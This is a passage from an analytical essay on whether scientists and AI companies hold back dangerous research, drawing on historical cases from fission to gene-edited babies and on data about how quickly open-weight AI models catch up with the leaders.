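Smaldino and McElreath also looked at real research and found, according to Times Higher Education, that statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect) had not improved in the social and behavioural sciences since researchers first warned about it in the early 1960s. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than Hill and Stein's, because large samples are expensive and small studies might have persisted for that reason alone.

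### From poor quality to danger

These studies measure quality, and a poor protein structure is not in itself dangerous. Haste may even make a finding less useful to someone who wants to do harm. More than a third of the structures in Hill and Stein's main sample were not detailed enough for designing drugs, and an attacker might have similar trouble using rushed work.

The effect on time carries over best. Scientists who fear a rival publish sooner, which leaves less time for a safety review. The review is probably one of the first things they cut, because it mostly protects other people, while extra experiments protect their own reputation. However, the biologists in the survey experiment cut their time by about a third but their planned checks by only 3.4 per cent. If a journal or employer insisted on a short review, scientists might still do it even under considerable competition.

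The selection model applies less well to caution about misuse. If careers reward output, scientists who use large samples should become rarer, because sample size affects almost everything a laboratory publishes. But most scientists never have a finding worth withholding, so caution about misuse would rarely prevent them from publishing a paper, and selection against it would be weak.

### Fission in 1939

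Early in 1939, after German chemists had reported splitting the uranium atom, Leo Szilard saw that a chain reaction might be possible if each split released new neutrons. He and Enrico Fermi were looking for these neutrons in New York. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, to suggest that they keep such results out of the journals. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with it, and the New York physicists asked the *Physical Review* to hold back their papers.

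The Paris group found the neutrons and published in March. One member had taken the manuscript to the airport himself so that it would reach *Nature* in London sooner. Szilard and his allies then asked Joliot-Curie to withhold further results, but he replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already had the story. In April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Within days the chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of nuclear explosives. The New York scientists also published their papers that month, since there was no longer any point in holding them back.

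The race for credit was only part of Joliot-Curie's motive. He also believed in international openness and had reason to doubt that every laboratory would keep quiet. But under the priority rule, scientists who kept the agreement would lose the credit to anyone who broke it.

American physicists did better in 1940, when a committee arranged for journals to record the date they received sensitive papers and delay publishing them. Authors could then keep their findings secret without losing credit for being first. One journal received a paper on the discovery of plutonium in January 1941 and printed it in 1946 with the original date. The war had also made physicists more willing to accept secrecy, so the dates alone can't explain the success. The secrecy was imperfect, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading fission researchers had stopped publishing and guessed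 that their work had become secret.

### Bird flu in 2011

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States submitted papers on how H5N1, a deadly bird flu, might come to spread between mammals. Both said the work would help people prepare for a pandemic. In December an American biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details, a request it had never made before.

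According to The New Atlantis, Fouchier reluctantly agreed to withhold details but doubted that this would work. He had a list of about 1,000 experts who should see the full results, and he thought that once more than ten people had them, "the information will be on the street". The editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, wanted a written government plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists. No such system existed. In 2012 the board withdrew its objection to revised versions, and both papers appeared in full.

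The norm of openness and the lack of a practical way to share the details selectively seem to have mattered more in this dispute than the priority rule. Fouchier had already presented his work at a conference, and a shortened paper in *Science* would still have established that he had done it.

Credit probably mattered more at the start, when the scientists chose a striking project that leading journals would want. *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research* (Imperiale and Relman, 2017), written by two microbiologists who had served on the board, quotes the board's later conclusion that it is difficult to limit access to findings once a study is complete. It also points out that since 1985 American policy has offered only two options for fundamental research: unrestricted publication and formal secrecy on national security grounds. Most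 agencies that fund the life sciences do not support secret research, so a scientist with a worrying result had no official middle course.

### Horsepox in 2018

Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to cause serious illness in people and may have died out in nature. The virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta synthesised it with money from Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to turn it into a smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980.

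Publication would give Evans credit for the first such synthesis, and he also wanted to settle the argument over whether it was possible. It would also bring attention from investors to Tonix, whose chief executive was one of the paper's three authors. The company announced the result in March 2017, months before any journal published it. A journal that rejects a paper can do little to stop its publication while other journals are free to accept it. Two journals turned this paper down, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

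The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz argued in 2018 that the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker, since other smallpox vaccines already existed. If he was right, the company's investors stood to gain little from the project in the long run, while the knowledge became available to everyone. Commercial interest did not keep the knowledge secret, because drug companies profit from disclosure. They must describe an invention to patent it, regulators ask for data, and published results impress doctors and shareholders.

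### The case for publishing

Scientists have reasons beyond self-interest to defend openness. Other people can check a published finding, and the kind of errors Smaldino and McElreath modeled would be even harder to catch if laboratories kept their methods secret. Health officials who learn from published research which changes in a flu virus to look for may also notice a dangerous strain sooner, and vaccine makers can start earlier.

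Imperiale and Relman quote a 1982 report in which a US National Academy of Sciences panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy. The panel argued that a country stays safe by keeping its research strong, and that research needs openness. Some people have blamed excessive secrecy for part of the Soviet Union's decline.

This is a good argument against making whole fields secret, but a weaker one against withholding a particular detail. Researchers could hold back a handful of findings and keep nearly all the benefits of openness, and the panel accepted limited restrictions in a few narrow areas. Scientists can also withhold part of a paper and still get credit for the work. When researchers discovered a new botulinum toxin that existing treatments apparently could not neutralise, they published the discovery but voluntarily left out the toxin's genetic sequence.

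Whether to publish a dangerous finding depends largely on whether defenders can use it faster than attackers can. A software company may repair a flaw within days of learning about it. A new vaccine usually takes much longer, and Imperiale and Relman think that the ability to respond to biological threats is falling behind the technology, citing the inadequate response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The case for publishing is therefore stronger when a remedy is cheap and quick than when the people warned can't yet do anything about the threat.

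### When profit favours secrecy

For most of its history, AI research followed the same rules as the rest of science. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, still worried mainly about too much openness. He asked whether the reputation researchers gain from a striking paper justifies the risk that others will misuse the work. One of his examples is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it that November. Meanwhile, other organisations were offering similar text generators to the public.

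Commercial motives then became more important. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing both competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some of its most valuable papers on generative AI by six months. The safety review in the earlier example was just as long, but here the employer wants the delay and pays its researchers well enough to accept it.

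Dasgupta, Barba Navaretti and their colleagues distinguish science from technology by how people treat knowledge, whatever the subject. Researchers in science earn credit by publishing, while those in technology, or their employers, use patents and secrecy to earn a profit. AI research moved from the first system towards the second as its products became valuable, although many of the same people were doing the work. Unlike a drug company, an AI company can keep its methods secret and still sell the product, because customers use the model over the internet without seeing how it works.

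Scientists who work for companies still want recognition. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) analyses the conflict between companies and employees who have what economists call a "taste for science". A company that forbids all publication may struggle to hire such people or have to pay them more. It can compromise by letting them publish whatever helps competitors least.

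Profit therefore slows publication, but it is a poor substitute for a safety review. Companies have most reason to hide what would help their rivals, which may differ from what would help criminals. Hagendorff ranks the forms in which people can share AI research by how easily others can use them, from a bare idea through a detailed paper and a trained model to a ready-made product. A company that withholds the paper may still sell the product, which keeps the training method from competitors but lets any paying customer use what the method produced. Keeping the method secret does not stop customers from misusing the product, though safety measures built into it may prevent some misuse.

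If a company keeps its training methods secret, outside researchers can't properly check its safety claims. Secrecy also prevents competitors from seeing whether the company is keeping to an understanding to slow down, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Companies also keep their methods secret only as long as secrecy benefits them. A company that is behind has less to hide and may gain customers, recruits and prestige by publishing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, along with a paper explaining how it had trained the model to reason. OpenAI had kept its methods for such models secret, but that gave DeepSeek no incentive to do the same.

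## The claim that someone else will do it anyway

DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. Cases like this make restraint look pointless, because if one developer abstains, another soon does the same work. People who use this replaceability argument to defend a dangerous project rely on four premises:

1. Others are able to do the work.
2. They are willing to do it.
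3. They would do it soon.
4. The result would be at least as bad.

If each of four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

### How the premises can fail

People can overestimate their rivals. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission might make a bomb possible, and at first he told nobody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

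Willingness is harder to judge than ability, partly because it depends on what everyone else does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country has no urgent need to race if rivals such as China are not planning to build AGI quickly. Racing anyway may give them a reason to start. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes the same problem with hypothetical companies that mistreat digital copies of human brains because they fear losing to a less scrupulous rival. If every company accepts that excuse, they create the competition they feared.

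Refusing to build a dangerous technology can be valuable even when somebody else is certain to build it, because the refusal may delay it. If the technology will cause 1,000 deaths a year, a six-month delay prevents about 500 deaths. The delay also postpones any benefits, but it is still worthwhile if the harm outweighs them or if people use the extra time to prepare.

The next developer may also be less careful, which is the main reason a cautious company might give for taking part. Suppose a project carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster if a careful developer runs it and a 20 per cent risk if a careless one does. Suppose also that if the careful developer refuses, there is a 60 per cent chance that a careless one will take over the project. Refusing then raises the overall risk from 10 per cent to 12 per cent (0.6 × 20). If the replacement were equally careful, refusing would cut the risk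 to 6 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the careful developer replaces the careless one, but AI companies usually build alongside each other. If the careless developer has a 60 per cent chance of building the technology regardless of what the careful one does, and either project could cause the disaster, the careful developer's entry raises the risk of disaster from 12 to about 21 per cent. A careful company might still do some good by publishing safety methods that others adopt, but that benefit would have to make up for the added danger.

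Gan used his simulation of three racing laboratories to estimate what one of them could achieve by holding back. When one cuts its capability research to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction that binding all three to the rule would bring. But when one laboratory makes only a small cut, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

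The replaceability argument also deals only with consequences, and many people think responsibility involves more. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (Douglas, 2014) compares scientists with arms makers and with companies whose chemicals can go into illegal drugs. Most people expect such companies to consider how buyers might use their goods, even if the companies intend no misuse. A sale does less harm if the customer could have bought the same weapon elsewhere, but few people would call that a complete defence.

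### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes somebody else does go ahead, even though nearly everyone who could have done so thought it was a mistake. Suppose 20 groups are each able to carry out a harmful project, all of them want what is best for the world, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging the project as safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 64 per cent. In general, if *N* groups each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is

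*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the goods' value. In their model, each group's estimate of a project's value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single group has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent. Errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but the project goes ahead even if only the most optimistic group favours it.

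The unilateralist's curse differs from a race because nobody needs to gain from being first. In the late 1970s, only four governments were believed to know how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny.

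A firm in a race may see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead, but a group that only wants to do good should see it as a warning. If 19 competent groups have considered a project and turned it down, a twentieth that favors it has probably missed something. Taking away the prize would end a race, but it would not fix the unilateralist's curse, in which the group that most overestimates a project's value goes ahead with it. Sharing evidence might correct that error, though it would not stop firms from racing for a prize.

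The 64 per cent figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all 20 relied on the same study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance that any of them proceeds could be as low as 5 per cent. The replaceability argument, by contrast, raises the chance. Each group that sees the danger can calculate a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the other 19 will proceed anyway, and may conclude that its restraint is useless. If they all reason like this, the project is certain to happen.

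Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups could share their evidence or take a majority vote. Groups that cannot communicate could each demand a higher expected benefit before acting. If the true values of projects average zero and vary as much as the errors in the groups' estimates, the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four.

One objection is that much progress has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember such mavericks mainly when they were right, and that a vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They add that scientists once deferred heavily to authority, which may have offset the curse, but now win honours for originality. Their advice seems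 most useful for irreversible acts and less useful for arguments, since others can still answer a mistaken argument.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. Only a few companies can train a leading model, which limits the number of possible mistakes. They also compete for a prize, so if one acts recklessly, it may be hard to tell whether it misjudged the risk or accepted it to win.

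### When publication helps attackers

Whether someone else would do it anyway also matters for publication, because a paper does little harm if criminals would have learned the same thing without it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether it helps defenders more than attackers.

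When Shevlane and Dafoe assess whether publishing a finding would help attackers, they count the chance that attackers would discover it themselves or hear it from each other, but not the chance that another researcher would soon publish it. They think researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories with the same dangerous result could all publish it, each correctly arguing that the others would publish it anyway.

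Something like this happened in 2019, when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile. They proved that other people could build such a model, but their version became public because they chose to publish it.

The rule works well for a field choosing its norms. It is harder on a researcher who follows it while everyone else publishes, because that researcher gives up the credit and may prevent nothing.

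Publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps experts who had nearly reached it, computer code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps those who could not afford to train one.

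Defenders gain most when a fix is cheap and easy to distribute, as software fixes usually are. But in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete fix was to replace the systems in each building. Criminals can use AI to exploit habits that are even harder to change. Some have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and people cannot easily stop trusting voices they know.

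For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research increases misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI may now be weakening the case for disclosing software flaws too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in October 2026 a Chinese model called GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

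Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the AI company Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a well-staffed technology company can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital.

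### Skill that nobody writes down

A published method may leave out a lot of what a reader needs to make it work, including practical skill that people learn by trial and error or from working with someone who already has it. Even with their spies' information, Soviet scientists needed years to build a bomb. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design relies so much on such skill that the ability to design the weapons could be partly lost if nobody practised it.

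Unwritten skill therefore weakens the claim that others could do the same work, but less so once many people have similar training. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

A trained AI model can also replace some of the skill. People can download and use one without knowing how to train it, and it may do work that would otherwise require an expert.

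The biosecurity scholar Gigi Gronvall argues that research with both good and bad uses would still take place under new limits on the pursuit of knowledge, and that its results would probably get out, particularly if many people were interested in them. The H5N1 dispute fits this view, since both papers eventually appeared in full.

Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, argues instead that spreading information is wrong if every use of it would be wrong, as with a way to kill all life on Earth. But he concedes that digital copies are cheap and hard to trace, and that enforcing any restriction online would be extremely difficult.

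Müller and Gronvall could both be right, because his argument is about what people should do and hers is about what they can achieve. His principle also covers few real findings, because most dangerous research has some good use. Her reply is strongest for famous results and weaker for technical details that few people are looking for. Even a famous result may take months or years to become useful to an attacker who lacks the necessary skill.

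### How quickly AI capabilities spread

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough idea of how soon others catch up with the leading AI companies. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

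Tests that developers cannot see in advance tend to show a larger gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report suggested only two. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of eight to ten months on private ones and four to six on public ones.

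The lag also varies by ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited Moonshot's Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

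Prices also fall quickly. According to Mozilla data reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) three years ago and costs $0.40 now, a 50-fold fall, or nearly fourfold each year. On cyber tasks that both models always solved in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

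These are prices for using a model through a company that runs it, and running one privately can be much harder. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people who download it could not run it, but the wait for a similarly capable model they can run is not very long. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

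### Followers need someone to follow

These lags measure how quickly followers catch up with a model that already exists, so they give less support than they seem to for the premise that others would act soon. A company that sees a rival succeed knows that the goal is possible, can hire the rival's staff and can often study the product. Without that rival, it would probably have taken longer to reach the same goal.

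One way to catch up is to train a model on another model's answers, a form of distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that distillation may let a company match a leading model's general abilities with several times less computing power. It doubts the saving reaches tenfold, which is roughly the computing disadvantage many Chinese and open-model developers face.

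About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 (train another model to imitate it), and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But a small copy loses much of the original's ability. R1 solved 80 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved 73 per cent and one with 1.5 billion solved 29 per cent. A company copying a leader's model also needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader moves further ahead in that time.

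Distillation and imitation mainly help companies catch up, so they would help much less if the leaders stopped. The argument that someone else will do it anyway is therefore weaker for a leading company than a four-month lag suggests, unless a competitor is about equally advanced. It is stronger for a follower that wants to release a model matching several already available, since refusing would do little to limit access to its capabilities.

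Even a short lag helps defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Once developers release an open-weight model, they can no longer withdraw it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards.

### If everyone published everything

Gan finds that his simulated laboratories would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately. If followers catch up by learning what leaders know, this sharing would leave nobody to catch up with, because all the laboratories would always have the same knowledge. Extra research by one laboratory would then bring the arrival date forward equally for all of them without improving its own chance of winning the prize, so the contest would disappear.

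Sharing also changes how each laboratory weighs the danger. With three laboratories, extra research by one speeds up the common project by only a third as much as it would have sped up a separate project of its own, but it adds the same danger for the group. The smaller speedup exactly offsets the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the danger, so each cuts capability research to almost nothing, as it would under a common rule.

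Gan identifies three ways in which real releases fall short of this:

- They come late, so the publisher keeps a head start. With the contest as strong as Gan assumes, six months' lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.6.
- Laboratories keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

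Nearly every laboratory would also have to share its findings, and Gan does not claim that they would do so without enforcement. A laboratory that read the others' findings and hid its own could get ahead, so its rivals would need a way to check that it was sharing.

Gan's model includes the danger that developers lose control of their own systems, but not the danger that criminals or hostile governments misuse what the developers publish. If research slowed as much as he calculates, these groups would have few new findings to exploit, but everything the laboratories already knew would reach them at once. Defenders would lose the months they now have to prepare.

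Today's open-weight releases differ from Gan's ideal in another way. Mozilla examined 16 notable releases and found that none included the full information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download it, but rival laboratories still lack some of the information needed to reproduce it. The developer therefore keeps some of its lead and still has some reason to race.

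## Technologies that people chose not to build

The replaceability argument gets stronger over longer periods. One company's refusal may delay a technology by only months or years, but over centuries somebody will probably build it. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the technological completion conjecture, which states that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

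Bostrom points out that, because of that condition, someone could accept the conjecture and still think that development will end before people have obtained everything. But the condition refers to science and technology in general, so the conclusion still applies to a banned technology if other research continues. Bostrom expects general progress to make a neglected technology easier to develop, until even a tiny effort would succeed.

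The conjecture sets no date, so a ban that lasted 300 years would be consistent with it. It is also about capabilities, which people may get in another way and don't have to use. A world that gave up nuclear reactors but got plenty of clean electricity from sunlight would still have the capability to produce it.

Bostrom mentions two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for any amount of research to reach. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, while continuing to develop other things. A permanent ban on a single technology would have to work in this second way.

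Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a banned technology. The chance that nobody has built it is about 60 per cent after 50 years (0.99⁵⁰), but less than 1 per cent after 500 years. If the yearly chance instead halves every decade because the ban becomes better established, the chance that nobody ever builds the technology is about 82 per cent. The conjecture therefore depends on whether the yearly chance falls towards zero quickly enough. Bostrom argues that progress raises the yearly chance, which is plausible, but 50 years of successful restraint can't settle the question.

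### Bans that held and bans that failed

*Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter by Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford, compares the conjecture that every possible technology will eventually be built with the history of attempts to ban technologies. Sandberg grants that the conjecture is strictly false, because there are more possible machines than anyone will ever have the time or materials to build. He thinks the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. Even without a ban, a technology may take a long time to be built. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers built most of it in 1991, although the workshops of his time could probably have built it.

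Many bans have failed. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but computer code was too easy to copy and send abroad. Decades of effort against recreational drugs have not stopped people from making them or inventing new ones. But in 1995 governments agreed to prohibit laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the bans worked simply because very few people wanted it.

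He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide on a ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when development is cheap and needs little space, incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. Research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself, because most researchers work openly and need funding, while a ban is less likely to deter criminals, who are already breaking the law.

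None of the bans on Sandberg's list was completely effective. He therefore expects somebody to develop cheap, deadly technologies eventually, regardless of the law. He drew his conditions from the same examples they fit well, so that fit is not an independent test.

### Technologies worth billions

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for tempting technologies that people pursued slowly or not at all. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, describes three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger in which people held back or showed caution despite a strong incentive to go ahead.

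- Geoengineering, which here means spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in reduced global warming and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research on it.
- Nuclear power spread widely after the 1950s, but many countries banned it or made it very expensive. In some cases this cost tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
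- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. The first such trial for a covid vaccine came after regulators had already approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa says he did not research most of these numbers carefully, though he expects them to be roughly right. It is less clear how much of the value any single decision-maker could have kept. A cooler planet benefits everybody, but whoever cooled it could not charge them for it. Vaccine makers might not have earned much more by selling the same doses two months earlier. Korzekwa thinks the real temptation could have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, and he calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

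He attributes much of the restraint to social attitudes. A drug company that defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers would have risked its standing among doctors and perhaps its survival. Regulators also have a personal reason for caution, since people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something good.

In a small field, such attitudes can depend on a few respected people. Korzekwa reports that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and that the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold within two years. Such a norm can therefore hold for decades and still collapse quickly.

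### Counting what did not happen

AI Impacts chose its cases because people had shown restraint, so the cases can't show how often restraint succeeds. Looking only at technologies in use has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the ones people gave up.

Suppose people have considered 100 tempting but dangerous technologies, built 70 of them and given up 30. If 20 of those 30 were ideas that scientists quietly dropped, historians will know of only 80 technologies and will conclude that people gave up one in eight, when the true figure is three in ten. A researcher who looks only for examples of restraint will find the other ten and none of the 70 that people built.

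Two other errors make restraint look more successful than it is. The first is to credit restraint when people may have given up a technology because it did not work. Sandberg counts a 1977 treaty against using the weather as a weapon among the successes, but the methods available at the time were limited and unreliable. The second is to assume that people are complying with an agreement when they are violating it in secret, an error that lasts until somebody exposes the violation.

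### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss the risks. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after another biologist objected.

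The recombinant DNA method was simple enough for many laboratories to adopt, and those that paused gave up a chance to be first with important results. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, while a few kinds of experiment should wait. The pause had lasted about seven months.

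Everyone stopped at once, so nobody lost priority to a rival, and the pause was short enough that nobody had to give up the work. The objectors were the people who would have done the experiments, so they understood the risks, and their colleagues found it hard to dismiss them as ignorant or hostile to science. Restraint was also partly in their own interest, since an accident could have led politicians to impose much stricter rules.

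Little money was at stake in 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on the method that November, during the pause, and Genentech, the first company to build a drug business on it, was not founded until 1976. In 1978, Genentech and a team at Harvard were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. Under the safety rules, the Harvard scientists had to take their experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech won with a gene that its partners had built chemically, a method the rules treated more leniently.

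American officials began to relax the rules in the late 1970s, as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree to a brief pause before an industry exists, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have continued to abstain if the danger had turned out to be real and the work had still become profitable.

### Biological weapons

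Nobody sells biological weapons on an open market, so the gain from having them is military. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. The country already had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable deterrent, and some of Nixon's advisers feared that American work on germ warfare would show poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale for less money. The United States therefore lost little by giving up the weapons, and doing so might have helped protect its military advantage.

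The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

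Von Neumann had warned in 1955 that a ban would reward cheating in this way, and without inspections the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught. Suspicion also contributed. A defector from the Soviet programme later said that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped. South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s, as two biologists recall in Think Global Health.

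Still, as far as is publicly known, the American decision has held for more than half a century, even after the discovery that the main rival had cheated. One state's restraint can therefore last without a reliable promise from the others, if it has another way to defend itself. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo on these weapons has slowed their spread even without enforcement, but he expects the risk to grow as the technology improves. The number of people who could make such weapons was limited in 1972 and has probably increased since.

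### Gene-edited babies

Changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had simpler ways to protect the children of infected fathers from the virus.

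Scientists in China and abroad condemned He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The court said he had broken the rules in pursuit of fame and wealth. He had apparently expected the credit that usually goes to whoever is first, but other scientists withheld it. Their response came too late to prevent the births, but it weakened the incentive for others to follow him.

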